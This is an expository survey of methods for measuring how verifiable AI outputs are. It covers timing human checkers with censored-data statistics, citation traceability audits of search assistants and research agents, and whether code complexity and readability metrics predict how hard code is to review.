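Worledge and colleagues left sentences without citations out of their timings. An annotator can see at once that nothing supports these sentences, so timing them would make the least verifiable sentences look like the quickest to verify. But by their counts, about 70% of Gemini's sentences had no citation, so Gemini's times describe only the remaining 30%. Leaving these sentences out also means that a developer could lower a system's average time by removing the citations that take longest to check.

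### Fast verdicts on wrong explanations

Worledge and colleagues did not test whether citations help people notice false statements. They point out that people may not examine citations closely enough to do so when checking is slow. Testing this requires claims already known to be true or false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) timed 80 crowdworkers as they judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool each other. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit.

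The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. The third saw a short explanation of why the claim was true or false, which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had generated from the same paragraphs. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation. The last two columns below split the claims by whether the single explanation gave the right verdict, even for groups that did not see it.

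| Evidence shown | Minutes per claim | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where explanation was right | Accuracy where explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 2.53 | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 1.01 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | – | – | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 2.7 | – | 87% | 43% |

The first two columns of figures show that the explanation gave the same accuracy in 40% of the time. But when it was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no evidence. If we treat the explanation as the output being checked, they caught 35% of the wrong explanations and wrongly flagged 13% of the right ones. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the time they took didn't indicate whether an explanation was wrong.

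The overall accuracies match only because of how often this model was right. Across the full set of 200 claims, its explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time. If *p* is that share and the accuracies in the table stay fixed, explanations and paragraphs give equal accuracy when:

> 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. Below that, people would do better with the paragraphs. A newer model would probably be right more often, which favours explanations, but its wrong explanations might also be harder to catch. In 41% of the cases where workers with only an explanation overcame a wrong one, they did so because the explanation contradicted itself, and better models presumably produce fewer such contradictions.

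More time did not reliably help. The group with both kinds of evidence took the longest, but when the explanation was wrong they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. The groups are small, so this difference could be chance. People evidently skimmed the paragraphs, with some help from an interface that highlighted keywords. Ten paragraphs come to about 1,900 words, so reading them all in 2.53 minutes would mean reading about 740 words a minute.

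*HoT* (2025) reports a similar result for a different aid. The researchers had a model highlight the facts it used from a question and mark where each appeared in its reasoning. They asked 63 students to check ten answers each, with or without the highlights. The highlights cut the average checking time by nearly a quarter, to 47 seconds. Students with highlights accepted more of the correct answers (84.5%, compared with 78.8% without) but caught fewer of the incorrect ones (54.8%). The highlights seem to have made students less willing to reject answers.

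### When raters run out of time

A rater can also spend the same time on two sets of outputs and do much worse on one. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters spent an average of 540 seconds on programs from the initial model and 558 seconds on programs from the trained one. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and the tests were more varied. Their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points. The researchers collected these data to rule out that raters had made less effort on the trained model's programs. Time alone would make the two sets seem almost equally verifiable.

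The time limit partly explains why the two averages are so close. Raters were already using 90% of their ten minutes before training, so the average had little room to rise. In the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for both models. Some may have needed four minutes and others twenty, but the recorded times are the same.

Statisticians call such times censored, meaning that the researcher knows the true time is longer than some value, but not by how much. Suppose ten raters check a claim with a limit of three minutes. Four reach a verdict, after 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 minutes, and the other six are still working when the time runs out. The average for the four who finished is 1.75 minutes, which badly understates how long the claim takes to check because it leaves out the six slower raters. The median for all ten must be over three minutes, since six of them needed longer than that.

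The average time among raters who finish can fall as a claim gets harder. If only one rater finishes checking a second claim and takes 1.2 minutes, that claim's average is 1.2 minutes and it looks easier than the first.

Recording the six unfinished times as three minutes gives an average of (7 + 18)/10 = 2.5 minutes. This is a valid lower bound, but it is still too low as an estimate. If the six had each needed ten minutes, the true average would be 6.7 minutes.

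A survival curve uses the unfinished times without guessing how long they would have been. It shows the share of raters, *S*(*t*), who have not reached a verdict by time *t*. The usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together one factor for each time at which someone finishes:

> *S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all finishing times up to *t*

Here *d* is the number of raters who finish at that time and *n* is the number still working just before it. For the first claim:

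| Minutes | Still working (*n*) | Finish (*d*) | Factor | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.6 |

The median is the time at which the curve falls to 0.5. This curve is still at 0.6 after three minutes, so a researcher can report only that the median is more than three minutes. The area under the curve up to three minutes is 2.5 minutes, which is also the average time if unfinished checks are counted as three minutes. Statisticians call this the restricted mean, and it is a fair summary if the researcher also states the three-minute limit.

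In this example, counting the unfinished raters would give the same curve, but the method matters more when people stop at different times. Suppose one of the six slow raters loses their internet connection after 1.75 minutes. Only seven people are still working just before the two-minute mark, so the last two factors become 6/7 and 5/6, and the curve ends at 0.8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.571. Leaving that rater out would give 5/9, or 0.556, and would ignore the fact that they had not finished after 1.75 minutes.

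The method assumes that people who stop early would otherwise have taken about as long as those who carry on. This is reasonable when someone loses their connection, but not when they give up because the claim is too hard to check. Many people checking the remark about villagers in the leap-year answer would give up for that reason. Researchers should count these people separately, or the curve will make the claim look quicker to check than it is.

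In many experiments, including Wen and colleagues', raters must answer when time runs out. These answers still count towards the miss rate, but their times are censored, because a rater who guesses at the deadline has not finished checking.

### Time at a fixed accuracy

A survival curve counts every verdict as an ending, whether or not it is correct, so a careless rater who approves everything after five seconds will make every part look easy to verify. Dividing correct verdicts by time doesn't solve this, because fast guessing still scores well. Someone who tossed a coin every second would give about 30 correct verdicts per minute, whereas in the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers of explanations gave 0.73 and readers of paragraphs gave 0.29.

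It is better to ask how long raters need to reach a chosen level of accuracy. Suppose two functions each contain a fault, and researchers randomly assign raters to different time limits, with new raters for each limit and function:

| Time limit | Detection rate, function A | Detection rate, function B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 40% |
| 2 minutes | 75% | 55% |
| 4 minutes | 85% | 65% |
| 8 minutes | 90% | 80% |

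Linear interpolation between neighbouring points suggests that raters reach 80% detection after about three minutes for function A and eight minutes for function B. If they had chosen their own time and stopped after two minutes on both, only the detection rates would have differed. For some parts, raters may not reach 80% detection at any time limit the researchers try, which is also worth reporting.

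The researchers have to assign the time limits because how long people choose to take depends on how hard they find the part. Si and colleagues found that among workers who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, longer times went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54). This is probably because workers who were confused or had difficult claims took longer and made more mistakes, not because thinking harder made them less accurate. Across all five groups, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.10).

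The false alarm rate also needs to stay fixed, so the study must include correct functions of the same kind, checked under the same time limits. Si and colleagues' comparison of paragraphs and explanations shows that equal overall accuracy is not enough. This design requires many raters. With 40 at each of four time limits, a single faulty function needs 160 people, before counting any for the correct functions.

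Many developers have models cite single sentences because a short citation should be easier for a person to check. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that models often attribute claims more accurately when they cite longer passages, but it did not measure how much short citations help people. It recommends recording the success rate and time per item to find out.

### Timing whole answers and code changes

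Most of the timing data from 2025 and 2026 covers units larger than a claim or a function. *HoT* timed whole answers. Zhu and colleagues report that their 19 students answered 306 items in total, in sessions that averaged 27.2 minutes. That is about 1.7 minutes per item, including any time spent on instructions. This average doesn't show whether answers with a written justification took longer than answers without one.

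For code, researchers have mostly timed pull requests, which are changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before they are added to the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. After the company announced this goal, pull requests it labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

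The 20% increase for AI-written code is in elapsed time, so it doesn't show that the code takes 20% longer to verify. A reviewer may read a change for ten minutes, ask a question, and return to it the next day. Waiting also depends on how busy reviewers are, and at this company the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Changes labelled as AI-written may also be more complex, which the adjustment for size would only partly correct. These changes received about 9% more human comments without going through more rounds of review, so reviewers may have given them somewhat more attention.

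Some reviewers may hardly have read the code. In the period He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, about half of pull requests received an approval without comment. It is impossible to tell from the timestamps whether those reviewers read the code carefully or only glanced at it.

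*On Autopilot?* (2026) shows the same difficulty in open-source projects. Pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed faster on average than those by people alone or by AI alone. But most of them closed without explicit review, so their short times are poor evidence that the code was easy to check.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones, by 0.81 places on average. These rankings reflect reviewers' own estimates of relative time, so an activity can rank lower while taking just as many minutes, if the others take longer. They also divide the work by activity, so they can't show which functions in a change took longest to check.

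## Audits of whether claims trace to sources

A claim is traceable if its citation leads to a source that supports it. Otherwise, the citation doesn't help a reader check the claim. Researchers audit traceability by opening the sources behind a model's answer and comparing them with the text. They don't need gold labels because they are checking only whether the source supports the claim, and a source can support a false claim.

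### From an answer to a score

An auditor splits the answer into sentences or smaller claims, decides which need a source, then opens each cited source and judges whether it supports the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) requires a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. It exempts little besides questions to the user and a system's statements about itself.

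They took their test of support from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Leaving out some formal conditions, it is:

> A source *P* supports a sentence *s* if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*."

A rater must understand a sentence before checking it against a source. "He was 25 years old" can be checked only if the conversation shows that it refers to George Harrison's age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues therefore asked raters whether they understood a sentence before showing them the source, because the source might have helped them fill in what the sentence left out. The raters then judged whether the source supported all of the information in the sentence. A sentence failed if it changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

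A source may support a claim without stating it. If it gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, a reader can work out that he was 25 when it came out. But raters can disagree about how much inference to allow. If a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, only a reader who knows that these films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy can confirm that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes.

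Liu and colleagues turn the verdicts into two scores:

> citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need a source
>
> citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Suppose a model writes four sentences about the calendar, with five citations:

| Sentence | Cited source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory XIII reformed the calendar with the bull *Inter gravissimas*. | Text of the bull | Full |
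| It removed ten days from October 1582. | Text of the bull | Full |
| | Encyclopedia article | Full |
| Britain changed over in 1752 and dropped eleven days. | Page that gives only the year | Partial |
| Most villagers took little notice. | Page on village architecture | None |

All four sentences need a source and two have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The page that gives only the year doesn't count, because nothing else supports the eleven days. If the model added a page that confirmed them, the two pages together would support the whole sentence, so both would count. Recall would rise to 3/4 and precision to 5/6.

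Other audits calculate metrics with the same names differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a citation counts towards precision if it fully or partially supports the claim. Under that rule, the original five citations have a precision of 4/5, or 0.8.

### What the audits found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four search assistants. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers judged the responses to 1,450 queries per system. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, with a recall of 58.7%, while YouChat had a recall of 11.1%. When three people judged the same 250 responses, pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time on each kind of judgment.

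Recent audits mostly use language models as judges. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with citations. They checked whether each link opened, and had a model judge whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of their results:

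| Model | Links that open | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic will therefore get too favourable an impression. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

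These figures don't show that citations have got worse since 2023, because the questions, the judges and the rule for which sentences a citation covers all differ. Liu and colleagues assign a citation only to the sentence that contains it. Onweller and colleagues also apply a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a model writes three sentences and ends with one citation, which supports only the last. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/3. Under Onweller and colleagues' rule, only one of the three claim-citation pairs passes, so the score is 33%. Some of the low scores may come from sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

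Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links hardly changed. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. This is plausible, but longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

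*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public search assistants and research agents and collected the answers in August 2025. A language model, GPT-5 by default, judged whether the cited sources supported the statements. Among five research agents, the share of citations that supported their statement ranged from 50.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5. The share for GPT-5's ordinary web search was 31.4%.

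The audit also compared every relevant statement with all the sources the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited them. It found that 12.5% of the statements from GPT-5's agent and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's had no support in any listed source.

Some of these numbers look doubtful. The paper's text reports 40.3% for Gemini instead of 50.3%, and four measures for GPT-5's agent are exactly 87.5% or 12.5%, which would be a surprising coincidence. The results are good evidence that unsupported citations were common, but they only weakly support a ranking of the systems.

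### Four cases behind one score

Citation recall falls both when a sentence has no source and when its source contradicts it. An early automatic measure, in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019), separated these cases. An automatic fact checker searched Wikipedia and labelled each sentence as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Both supported and refuted sentences counted as verified. For example, if four sentences out of ten are supported, one is refuted and five lack enough information, then five are verified. The supported share is 4/10 of all sentences and 4/5 of verified ones.

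This score is closer to verifiability than citation recall is, because a reader who shows that a claim is false has checked it. But the score also depends on how good the checker is. Even for sentences from Wikipedia articles, the checker labelled only about 37% as supported. On text written by models, it found 45.7% of the sentences that human annotators had labelled as supported and 5.8% of those they had labelled as refuted. A person might well be able to check a sentence that the checker left undecided.

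Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. Liu and colleagues warn that verifiability is not factuality, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. A single traceability score can therefore confuse four cases:

| Case | Example | Counts as supported? | How a reader could find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and sourced | "The bull removed ten days from October 1582", linked to the bull | Yes | There is none |
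| False but faithfully sourced | "Britain changed over in 1725", linked to a page with that misprint | Yes | By consulting a different source |
| True but unsourced | "Britain changed over in 1752", with no link | No | By noticing that there is no link |
| Falsely sourced | "Most villagers took little notice", linked to a page on village architecture | No | By opening the link |

A claim can be true or false whether or not its cited source supports it. Suppose one answer has eight true sentences with good sources and two true sentences with none. Another has six true sentences with good sources, two false ones copied faithfully from bad sources, and two false ones with irrelevant sources. Both answers have a citation recall of 0.8, but the first contains no errors and the second contains four. Checking the sources of the two copied errors would mislead a reader further, because the sources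 appear to confirm them.

True but unsourced claims are probably common, since models answer many questions without searching. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model judge scored the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.97 when it didn't search and 3.50 when it did, and the other three models also scored higher without searching. The models chose when to search, so the prompts they answered from memory were probably easier. Still, an auditor who treated missing sources as a sign of error would have ranked the answers written without searching below the others, even though they were more factual on average.

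When an answer draws on a search, a claim without a citation may still have a source. Amani and colleagues found that some claims rested on pages that the model had retrieved but not cited, so a reader can't trace them even though the evidence was available. Claims with no basis in the search results were often inaccurate.

### Invented sources and sources that nearly fit

An invented source is often easy to expose, because the link doesn't open or a search for the title finds nothing. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, automated the link check. Their program requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They treat the address as invented unless the archive has a copy, which would show that the page once existed.

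Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed, though some of these may have been real because the archive is incomplete. Rao and colleagues then gave three models the program and let them correct their own citations. The share of links that failed, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell to under 1%. The program could not classify some other links, often because they were behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors.

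Checking only that a cited source exists misses most bad citations when most of them lead to real sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents. Only about 35 had invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the rest, or roughly 768, pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. An existence check alone would therefore catch 35 of about 803 bad citations, or 4%.

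A citation to an unrelated paper is fairly easy to reject, since the title or abstract may be enough. A long source on the right topic that supports almost all of the claim is much harder to judge. Suppose a history of the calendar reports that *some* parishes complained about the change of 1752, and a model cites it for the claim that villagers *generally* opposed the change. The place, date and subject all match, so a reader has to find the passage, notice that "some" has become "generally", and check that no other chapter supports the stronger claim.

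*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) is about claims that are worded more strongly than the cited passage warrants. Annotators had to use only the passage and ignore any outside knowledge suggesting the claim might be true. Without this rule, someone who already believed the claim could easily overlook that the passage doesn't fully support it.

### Where the evidence is in the source

In Rashkin and colleagues' test, the source can be a whole document, a paragraph or a sentence. This choice affects how long a reader needs to check a claim. At 240 words a minute, a 12,000-word paper takes 50 minutes to read and a 500-word page takes about two. The quotes in Worledge and colleagues' quoted answers averaged 14.5 words, which take about four seconds to read.

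These reading times are upper limits when the source supports the claim, because the reader can stop at the first supporting passage. To establish that a document doesn't support a claim, the reader has to read all of it or trust a keyword search. Unsupported claims therefore take the longest to check when the citation is to a whole document. If the citation includes a quotation, the reader can reject it after seeing that the quoted words don't support the claim, although the rest of the document might.

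*InsightRAG* (2026) gives a model judge a cited paper with its pages marked. The judge must return a verdict on whether the paper supports the claim, along with the strongest passage and its page number. A person can confirm a verdict of support by reading that one page. When the verdict is that the paper doesn't support the claim, the judge returns the closest passage it found, but a person who wants to be sure still has to read the rest of the paper.

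A short quotation can also mislead. Suppose a book contains the sentence "It is a myth that most villagers took little notice." A model could quote the last five words exactly and reverse the meaning. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a check of whether the full document supports the extracted snippet, and labels failures "snippet missing context". A reader who sees only the snippet can't make this check, so a quotation needs a link to the surrounding text.

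### Whether model judges agree with people

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed around 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a claim. Collecting these from people would have cost too much, so they used a model. In 100 cases that people also labeled, the model's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with the human labels. If the model and the people each judged half of the cases as supported, they agreed on 81% of them.

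*Who is the Agent to Blame?* tests an automatic procedure for finding where in a research agent a citation mistake arose. The procedure agreed with graduate students on 75% of the relevant sentences in a sample of 50, though locating a mistake is a somewhat different task from checking whether a claim traces to its source. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but that review doesn't measure how often the final judge agreed with people.

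Imperfect agreement shifts the audit figures, and averaging over more claims doesn't remove the error. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict 75% of the time, for supported and unsupported claims alike. If the sources really support 90% of one model's claims, the judge will report:

> 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

A model whose true rate is 60% will have a measured rate of 55%. Both models look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15. If the judge also makes different mistakes on different models' writing, the ranking can change. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour some outputs, including those of the model used as the judge.

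Checking a judge against people requires both to assess the same claims. Hwang and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often check their judges by asking people which of two reports they prefer overall. Someone may prefer a report because it is clearer or more complete, so agreement about preferences is poor evidence that the judge is right about citations. In their own study, Hwang and colleagues also had experts pick five to eight central claims from each report and assess the support for each.

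Audits also differ in how they treat sources that the judge can't open. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude these sources, roughly 15% of links, from calculations that need the text. *InsightRAG* marks as unsupported any reference it can't verify. If 15 of 100 citations can't be opened and 60 of the other 85 support their claims, the score is 71% under the first rule and 60% under the second. A paywalled source may still fully support the claim, and a reader with a subscription could quickly confirm it.

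## Code complexity and readability metrics

A program can compute complexity and readability metrics from the code itself, such as the number of branches in a function. Developers use several of these metrics to decide which code to simplify. To serve as a proxy for verifiability, the metrics would have to predict how long people take to check code or how often they find its faults.

### Branches and nesting

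Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is a count of the branching in a piece of code. To calculate it, draw the code as a graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run together, and each edge is a possible move from one block to the next. Then:

> cyclomatic complexity = *E* − *N* + 2*P*

Here *E* is the number of edges, *N* is the number of nodes, and *P* is the number of separate graphs, one for each function. For a single function, the result equals the number of decisions plus one. Take two small functions:

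```
def flat(a, b, c):
    n = 0
    if a:
        n += 1
    if b:
        n += 1
    if c:
        n += 1
    return n

def nested(a, b, c):
    n = 0
    if a:
        if b:
            if c:
                n = 1
    return n
```

The graph of `flat` has seven nodes and nine edges, so it scores 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. The graph of `nested` has five nodes and seven edges, so it scores 7 − 5 + 2 = 4. Both functions contain three decisions.

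Nested code can be harder to follow because the reader has to remember which conditions already hold. In 2017 SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity, a metric that accounts for this. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as an `if`, a loop or a run of the same logical operator. An `if` or loop inside another one adds a further point for each level of nesting. `flat` scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and `nested` scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

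A rater who runs the code instead of reading it might rank the two functions in the opposite order. `flat` has eight possible routes, since each of its three conditions can hold or fail independently, but `nested` has only four. Testing every route therefore takes twice as many tests for `flat`, although its cognitive complexity is half that of `nested`.

### Symbols and size

Halstead measures are based on the symbols in the code. They divide these into operators, such as `return`, `%` and `and`, and operands, which are names and values. The most common measure is volume:

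> volume = total symbols × log₂(distinct symbols)

The leap-year function from the opening example wrongly rejects 2000. A correct version returns `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`. Excluding punctuation and the first line, the faulty version has 12 symbols (9 distinct) and the correct one has 18 (11 distinct). The cyclomatic scores below count each `and` or `or` as a decision, as many tools do.

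| Metric | Faulty version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 3 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Halstead volume | 38 | 62 |

All three metrics rate the faulty version as simpler, because the fault is a missing condition. A reviewer who used them to decide where to look would give the faulty version less attention than the correct one.

The maintainability index combines volume (*V*), cyclomatic complexity (*C*) and lines of code (*L*) into one score. In a common version, 100 is the maximum and a higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain:

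> index = (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23*C* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100/171

Halving both the volume and the number of lines adds (5.2 + 16.2) × ln 2 × 100/171, or about 8.7 points, whatever the code does.

### Time, ratings and correct answers

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tests whether cognitive complexity predicts how hard code is to understand. It combines data from ten earlier experiments with human participants, covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 individual assessments. For each experiment, the researchers averaged the results for each snippet and correlated these averages with the snippets' cognitive complexity. They then pooled the correlations.

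| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how easy the code is to understand | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Time combined with wrong answers | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over more complex snippets and rated them as harder, but did not reliably get more answers wrong. In some experiments they did better on the complex ones. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think that participants made up for the difficulty by spending more time. If so, cognitive complexity may measure how much effort checking takes but not whether people find the bugs.

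Complexity may predict how many faults readers detect under a time limit, even if it doesn't predict this otherwise. Suppose that readers need four minutes to understand a simple function and fifteen to understand a complex one, and that those who finish catch 90% of the faults in either. The detection rates are equal when time is unlimited, but with a limit of ten minutes, most readers of the complex function will have to guess.

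Checking code also requires more than understanding what it does. Participants mostly worked out what a program would output, answered questions about it, or filled in missing pieces. Someone can correctly say that the leap-year function returns "false" for 2000 without knowing that it should return "true". An earlier study of first-year programming students, by Kasto and colleagues, hints that this difference matters. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, it found that cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were correlated with how well students traced code by hand, but no metric was significantly correlated with how well they explained the code's purpose.

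Only one of the ten experiments asked people to find a bug. It timed 72 professional programmers on six C# snippets, but its data don't include how many found the bug, so the pooled results have no bug detection rates. Most of the code was also simple. In nine of the ten experiments, the median snippet had a cognitive complexity of 4 or less, so `nested` would have been among the harder ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about long, tangled functions.

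Scalabrino and colleagues ran one of these ten experiments. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) reports that 63 professional developers made 444 assessments of Java methods in it. The researchers tested 121 metrics, including ones for documentation and developers' experience. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one metric correlated even weakly with time (0.11), and eight correlated weakly with ratings, the strongest at −0.13. Scalabrino and colleagues concluded that no single metric captured how understandable the code was. Combinations of metrics did somewhat better, and a later reanalysis by Trockman and colleagues found a small but statistically significant relationship.

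These correlations are much weaker than the pooled 0.54. Averaging over many readers may explain part of the gap, since it removes much of the difference between fast and slow readers and so strengthens the correlation. The pooled figure applies to the typical time for a snippet, and complexity will predict any one reader's time less well. Results also varied widely between experiments, so a team that wants to use cognitive complexity to estimate review time should first test it on its own code and reviewers.

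### Predicting what people find readable

To build a learned readability model, researchers ask people to rate code snippets, then fit a model that predicts the ratings from features such as line length, indentation and the choice of names. Readability here means how easily a person can take in the code on the page, and readable code can still be hard to understand.

People disagree about how readable code is, which limits how accurately any model can predict their ratings. In a widely used dataset of 200 Java snippets, nine people rated each snippet on a five-point scale. *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering* (2024) found that their ratings of the same snippet had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so an average of nine ratings has a standard error of about 0.9/√9, or 0.3 points. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered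 Approach* (2024) notes that in earlier studies one person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the group average. A model that predicted the average perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.5 with one person's ratings. The same paper compared existing readability models with developers' ratings of Java code written by a language model. The correlations were fairly low, and only one readability model reached a moderate correlation.

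Asking a language model to rate the code works no better on the available evidence. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models score 656 snippets that people had already rated. The correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. The Java correlation means that the models' scores account for about 6% of the variation in human ratings. A conventional readability model reached a correlation of 0.31 on the Java code. The language models rated 65% of the snippets as readable, compared with 44% for people.

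Current models may do better than the ten that Ouédraogo and colleagues tested. Six of those had only four to seven billion parameters, and the strongest were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The low result for Python could also come partly from the ratings, since people called under 2% of the Python snippets unreadable, and a narrow spread of ratings makes any correlation smaller. A narrow spread can't explain the result for CUDA, where people called 31% of the snippets unreadable and 16% readable.

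Even a model that predicted readability ratings more accurately would only be predicting opinions. *Back to the Future* (2026) tests a new readability model on 1,100 snippets and checks whether its scores fall when the researchers make code less readable. The second test resembles planting an error, because the researchers know what they changed, but they change the code's readability rather than its correctness. An equivalent test for verifiability would give people more and less readable versions of a faulty function and count how many find the fault. The leap-year function is short and has a clear name, so it would probably score well for readability, but many readers would still miss its fault.

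### Complexity in code that models write

The largest comparison of human-written and model-written code covers 787,562 functions from open-source projects. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had three language models write their own version of each function from its description. They then ran static analysers, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it, and compared the number of findings with the code's complexity.

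For Java functions that people wrote, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and Halstead volume each had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of findings. After adjusting for lines of code, the correlations were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.05. The adjustment removes the part of a correlation that size can account for. If *r* is the correlation between two quantities, and *c*, *f* and *s* stand for complexity, findings and size:

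> adjusted correlation = (*r*(*c*,*f*) − *r*(*c*,*s*) × *r*(*f*,*s*)) / √((1 − *r*(*c*,*s*)²)(1 − *r*(*f*,*s*)²))

The correlation between findings and size was 0.55. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between complexity and size, the correlation between complexity and findings after adjusting for size is (0.49 − 0.44)/0.50, or 0.10. Complex functions have more findings mainly because they are longer, so counting lines would predict the findings nearly as well. Complexity predicted security findings even less well. After the adjustment, no metric had a correlation stronger than 0.21 with the number of security findings, for any language or author.

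These results are based on what analysers flag, including harmless untidiness such as unused parameters, and no person checked the code for errors. About 14% of the findings in the human-written Java were warnings that a function was too complex, so complexity was partly being correlated with itself. This overlap should have made the correlation larger, yet it almost disappeared after the adjustment for size.

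Improta and colleagues also show how the metrics can overrate model-written code. In Python, the models' functions averaged 6.6 lines, compared with 12.8 for the human ones, and scored 7.9 points higher on the maintainability index. The formula predicts a gap of about 9 points from each group's average volume, complexity and length, so the size of the functions can account for the whole advantage. They think the models' code is shorter partly because it leaves out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The leap-year function has a similar omission, which also improves its score.

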